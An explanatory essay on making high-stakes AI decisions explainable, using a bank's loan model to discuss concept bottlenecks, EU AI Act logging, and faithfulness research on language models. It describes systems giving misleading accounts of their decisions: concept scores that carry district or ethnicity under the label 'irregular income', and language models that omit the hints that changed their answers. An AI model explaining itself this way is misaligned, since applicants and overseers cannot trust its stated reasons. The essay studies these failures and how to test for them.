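The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should not make high-stakes decisions with models that need a separate explanation. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users can't tell which.

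Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She finds that when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age and income, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, the program that scores defendants. A defendant can check the rules by hand, and will notice if a clerk has typed in the wrong number of offences.

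The argument about imperfect explanations is weaker than it seems, because it applies to explanations of a whole model. An applicant needs an explanation of one decision, which can be exactly right without being able to replace the model. If the bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed their income, then "your debts exceed your income" is a true explanation for an applicant whose debts do, however complicated the rest of the model is. Rudin's practical point still stands, because the applicant can't check whether the explanation is true.

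The bank can test the claim about accuracy by building a simple model and a complex one from the same data. If they are equally accurate, the bank has little reason to choose the complex one. If the simple model is one percentage point less accurate, it will make 1,000 more mistakes in 100,000 applications, including refusing some people who would have repaid. The bank would then have to weigh those refusals against the benefit of explanations that everyone can check. If it chose the more accurate model, the Harvard group would want someone to monitor whether the errors fall mainly on protected groups.

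Raw data is a harder problem for Rudin's view. One pixel of a photograph means nothing by itself, so a table of points for 1,200 pixels would be as opaque as Günther and Kasirzadeh's program for recognising dogs. Rudin accepts that images need neural networks, and has helped to develop networks that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. The bank's new system is in between, because a single payment of £43 has a meaning, but a list of 3,000 payments doesn't show whether someone's income is regular.

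### Making the decision pass through concepts

One solution is to have the system first turn the raw data into terms that people use, and then decide from those terms alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues set out a general method for neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The bank could follow it in five steps:

1. It chooses a concept vocabulary, the list of terms in which the system will explain itself, such as "irregular income" and "missed rent".
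2. Staff go through past applicants' accounts and mark which concepts apply to each.
3. The bank trains a first model, $g$, to read an account $x$ and give each concept a score between 0 and 1.
4. It trains a second, simple model, $f$, to estimate the risk from the concept scores. The second model never receives the account itself.
5. For each new applicant the system calculates $\hat c=g(x)$ and then $\hat y=f(\hat c)$, and saves both.

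Suppose the second model estimates the risk as

$$\hat y = 5 + 25\,c_{\text{irregular income}} + 30\,c_{\text{missed rent}}$$

per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%. An applicant scores 0.9 for irregular income and 0 for missed rent, so her estimated risk is 27.5% and the bank refuses her. She replies that her employer pays her every three months, always on time. A member of staff sets the score for irregular income to 0, the risk falls to 5%, and the bank approves the loan. Nobody had to retrain anything, and the correction changed the decision because the concept really was part of the calculation.

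The main drawback is the work of labelling. If the bank chooses 20 concepts and 5,000 accounts, staff have to make 100,000 judgements. At a minute each, that takes 1,667 hours, or about a year of one person's working time. Staff may also disagree about what counts as irregular, so the bank should have two people label some of the accounts independently. If staff can't agree on what a term means, the applicant won't learn much from an explanation that uses it.

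The method can also reduce accuracy, because the second model doesn't receive any information that the vocabulary leaves out. Koh and colleagues tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. An ordinary network identified about 82% of the birds. A bottleneck model identified about 80% when its two parts were trained together and about 76% when they were trained separately. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts were signs that doctors already look for, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. A good vocabulary may therefore avoid this loss of accuracy, but someone has to know the subject well enough to write it.

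### When a concept carries something else

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose the bank trains both parts of its system together to predict repayment, and applicants from one district have repaid less often in the past. The vocabulary has no concept for districts, but the first model can still pass on where applicants live by giving people with irregular incomes a score of 0.9 if they live in that district and 0.7 if they live elsewhere.

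The bank now refuses one applicant with an estimated risk of 27.5% and approves another with a risk of 22.5%, though their incomes are equally irregular and neither has missed rent. The refusal letter cites irregular income, which is accurate according to the formula, but the decisions differed because of where the applicants live. Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei, Doshi-Velez and colleagues described it in 2021.

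The bank could prevent this kind of leakage by passing on only a yes or a no for each concept. Both applicants would then have a risk of 30%, and the bank would refuse both. The explanation would be accurate, but the system could no longer distinguish a slightly irregular income from a very irregular one. Training the two parts separately, with the staff's own labels, also removes the reward for putting extra information in the scores. That version lost the most accuracy in the bird experiment, but some of the advantage of training the parts together may have come from leakage.

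To detect leakage, the bank needs data on the facts that might be leaking. Suppose some applicants agree to state their ethnicity, and staff judge that 15% of those in each of two ethnic groups have irregular incomes. If the system reports 15% for one group and 40% for the other, it is using something connected with ethnicity and reporting it as irregular income. Without the ethnicity data, the bank would see only that the system reports irregular incomes a little too often.

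The Harvard group wanted the law to let designers collect such data for testing, and European law has since moved in this direction. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, generally lets companies that supply or use AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only suppliers of "high-risk" systems could do so. A bank that buys its scoring system from another company can therefore now run this test itself.

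### What the bank has to keep, and for how long

The bank should store each applicant's account data, the concept scores, the final score, the letter, and the versions of both models. Without the concept scores, the complaints officer would find it hard to tell which model was at fault. If the score for irregular income is 0.9 but the account shows steady pay, the first model scored the account incorrectly. If the concept scores are right and the decision still looks wrong, the fault lies in how the second model weighed them.

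The AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to log events automatically while they operate. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

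The logging duty is limited, and a log of events does not explain a decision. The Act covers a system already in use before the duty starts only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that introduces its system in November 2027 may not have to log anything under these rules. The six-month retention period is also too short for a customer who sues after three years, unless another law requires the bank to keep the records longer.

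### When a dispute turns on something nobody recorded

Suppose an applicant claims that the system penalised her for taking maternity leave. The bank's vocabulary doesn't include maternity leave, and nobody recorded which applicants had taken it. The system may still have used her leave, which it could infer from a nine-month drop in her salary and payments to baby shops.

The system can't answer in terms of maternity leave until someone gives it the concept. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe several options. If the designers made the system easy to update, they may be able to train it quickly to recognise a substitute for the missing term. The two sides can also agree on a substitute, perhaps through a third party, or agree to settle the matter with other evidence, such as statistics.

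In this case, the bank could search old accounts for maternity payments and compare those applicants with others who had similar incomes and debts. It could also rerun the system on the applicant's own account after replacing the nine months of reduced pay with her normal salary and removing the purchases from baby shops. An approval would show that at least one of those changes mattered. To separate the effect of maternity leave from that of low income in general, the bank would need to compare her with people whose pay fell for another reason.

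All of this depends on the bank having kept the accounts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that when evidence is missing, a court may already assume that it would have counted against the party that should have had it, or hold that party liable for keeping unreasonable records. That gives the bank a reason to keep more than its current vocabulary requires, although privacy is a good reason to keep less.

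### Keeping explanations in step with the system

A year later the bank retrains its system on newer loans. The concepts keep their names, but their scores may change. More people now have several part-time jobs, so a model trained on last year's accounts may score their incomes as irregular when staff no longer would.

The bank therefore has to repeat its checks with each update. It can keep a fixed set of accounts with trusted labels and test whether the new version still scores the concepts correctly. It should change the facts cited in its letters and see whether the decisions change as the letters imply. It should repeat the test for leakage, since a model can pick up a new proxy from new data. It also has to keep the old version in case someone challenges an old decision.

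XPLAIN avoided much of this work. After changing the facts or principles, people could have it write the program again and record the new reasons. A trained model provides no such record, so people have to test it again instead.

### Training a language model to explain itself

A language model can give reasons in words without a predefined list of concepts, but those reasons often leave out what influenced its answer. To address this, researchers have begun to measure what influences a model's answers and then train the model to report those influences.

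In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They arranged for the hint to change the answer about half the time. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

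| Model predicting the effect of the hint | Completely correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's behaviour | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own behaviour | 83.4% |

Before training, Qwen rarely recognised that a hint had mattered, predicting a change only 8.6% of the time. Training helped Qwen much more than it helped a different model. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting what would happen if researchers altered Qwen's internal activations (64.0% to 54.1%).

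In another part of the study, models learned to describe which inputs set off particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B did this about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, and both did better than a Llama model almost nine times larger. The advantage seems to come from similar internals, so an outside auditor with a closely related model might not need the bank's own system to explain itself.

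The trained copy explains the original model, which the researchers left unchanged. If a bank replaced the original with the copy, the explanations would describe a model the bank no longer used. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of three kinds of question, and showed that the method works for all three. They did not show that a copy trained on one kind can answer another.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

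In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention an influence on their answer in an ordinary explanation. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stays late", the model answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. The word changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

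If $I$ is 1 when the insertion changed the answer, and $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions it, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model gets no credit for mentioning an inserted word that did not change the answer. The inserted word changed the answer in exactly half of the cases, so a model that always mentioned it would be right only half the time.

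The researchers trained two small models, some on inserted words and some on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They scored the models by the correlation between $I$ and $M$, which started near zero. After training, it was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 on opinions. (The paper gives the same two figures for opinions under a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake.)

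The other method taught the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to detect this influence, but still didn't mention the insertion when they explained their answers.

Even with a correlation of 0.66, most mentions of an influence could be false in everyday use if that influence rarely changes decisions. If the model mentions the insertion in half of the cases, 0.66 means that it is right 83% of the time, since $(1+0.66)/2=0.83$. Suppose a bank's model had the same error rates, but a certain remark in the file changed only 50 decisions in 1,000. The explanations would correctly mention the remark in about 42 of those cases and omit it in 8. They would also mention it in about 162 of the 950 cases where it made no difference, so only about one mention in five would be true.

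There is also some doubt about what the models learned. Before training, the researchers labelled which insertions mattered, and they didn't update these labels as the models changed, so part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues warn that this may remove context that a person checking the decision would need.

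### How far the training carries over

The improvement carried over well to new sets of questions, where the best score was 0.69, but badly to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.18 on opinions when trained only on inserted words. Training on opinions didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka found in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) that training a model to explain its answers in one way can carry over to other ways of explaining them. They hid one word of a text at a time to find the word that most affected the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. To test an explanation, they hid the word the model named and checked whether the model's answer changed.

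Training raised the share of explanations that passed from 12% to 30% for the smaller of two models when it judged whether short messages were positive or negative. That is still low, but hiding a single word often can't change the answer, and even the explanations the model learned from passed only 34% of the time. When the researchers let the model name as many words as it liked, the share rose from 22% to 45%, although it had practised naming only one. Models trained in one style of explanation, such as naming important words, also improved in others, such as rewriting the text to reverse their answer. On news articles, however, the smaller model got worse at naming the word that mattered.

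For the bank, transfer between influences matters more than transfer between styles. The bank can train a model to report that a colleague's opinion influenced it, because the bank can plant opinions and measure their effect. It can't do this for an influence that nobody has thought of, and there is little evidence so far that training on known influences will lead a model to report unknown ones. Researchers controlled every influence they tested, both in the work that trained models to report on their own computations and in Plunkett and colleagues' work on preferences.

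### Which costs language models remove

Language models reduce the problem of a fixed vocabulary more than any of the other drawbacks the Harvard group listed in 2017. If an applicant asks about maternity leave, the bank can have a language model search stored accounts for signs of it the same afternoon. A language model could also do most of the labelling for a concept bottleneck, so staff would check a sample of its labels instead of spending a year making 100,000 judgements.

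Someone still has to keep the accounts and the old versions of the system, because a language model can't search data that the bank has deleted. Testing is still necessary too, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* advises always checking a model's account of itself with more rigorous methods, such as experiments that change its inputs, when the stakes are high. Upkeep may even cost more, because a bank that has trained a model to explain itself has to measure the influences on its answers again after each update and then repeat the training.

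Removing the fixed vocabulary also removes a safeguard. In the concept bottleneck, "irregular income" was a number that the second model used, so staff could change it and see the risk fall from 27.5% to 5%. A language model can write "irregular income" in a letter whether or not anything in its processing corresponds to those words. To find out, the bank has to change the applicant's income in the account and run the model again, many times if its answers vary.
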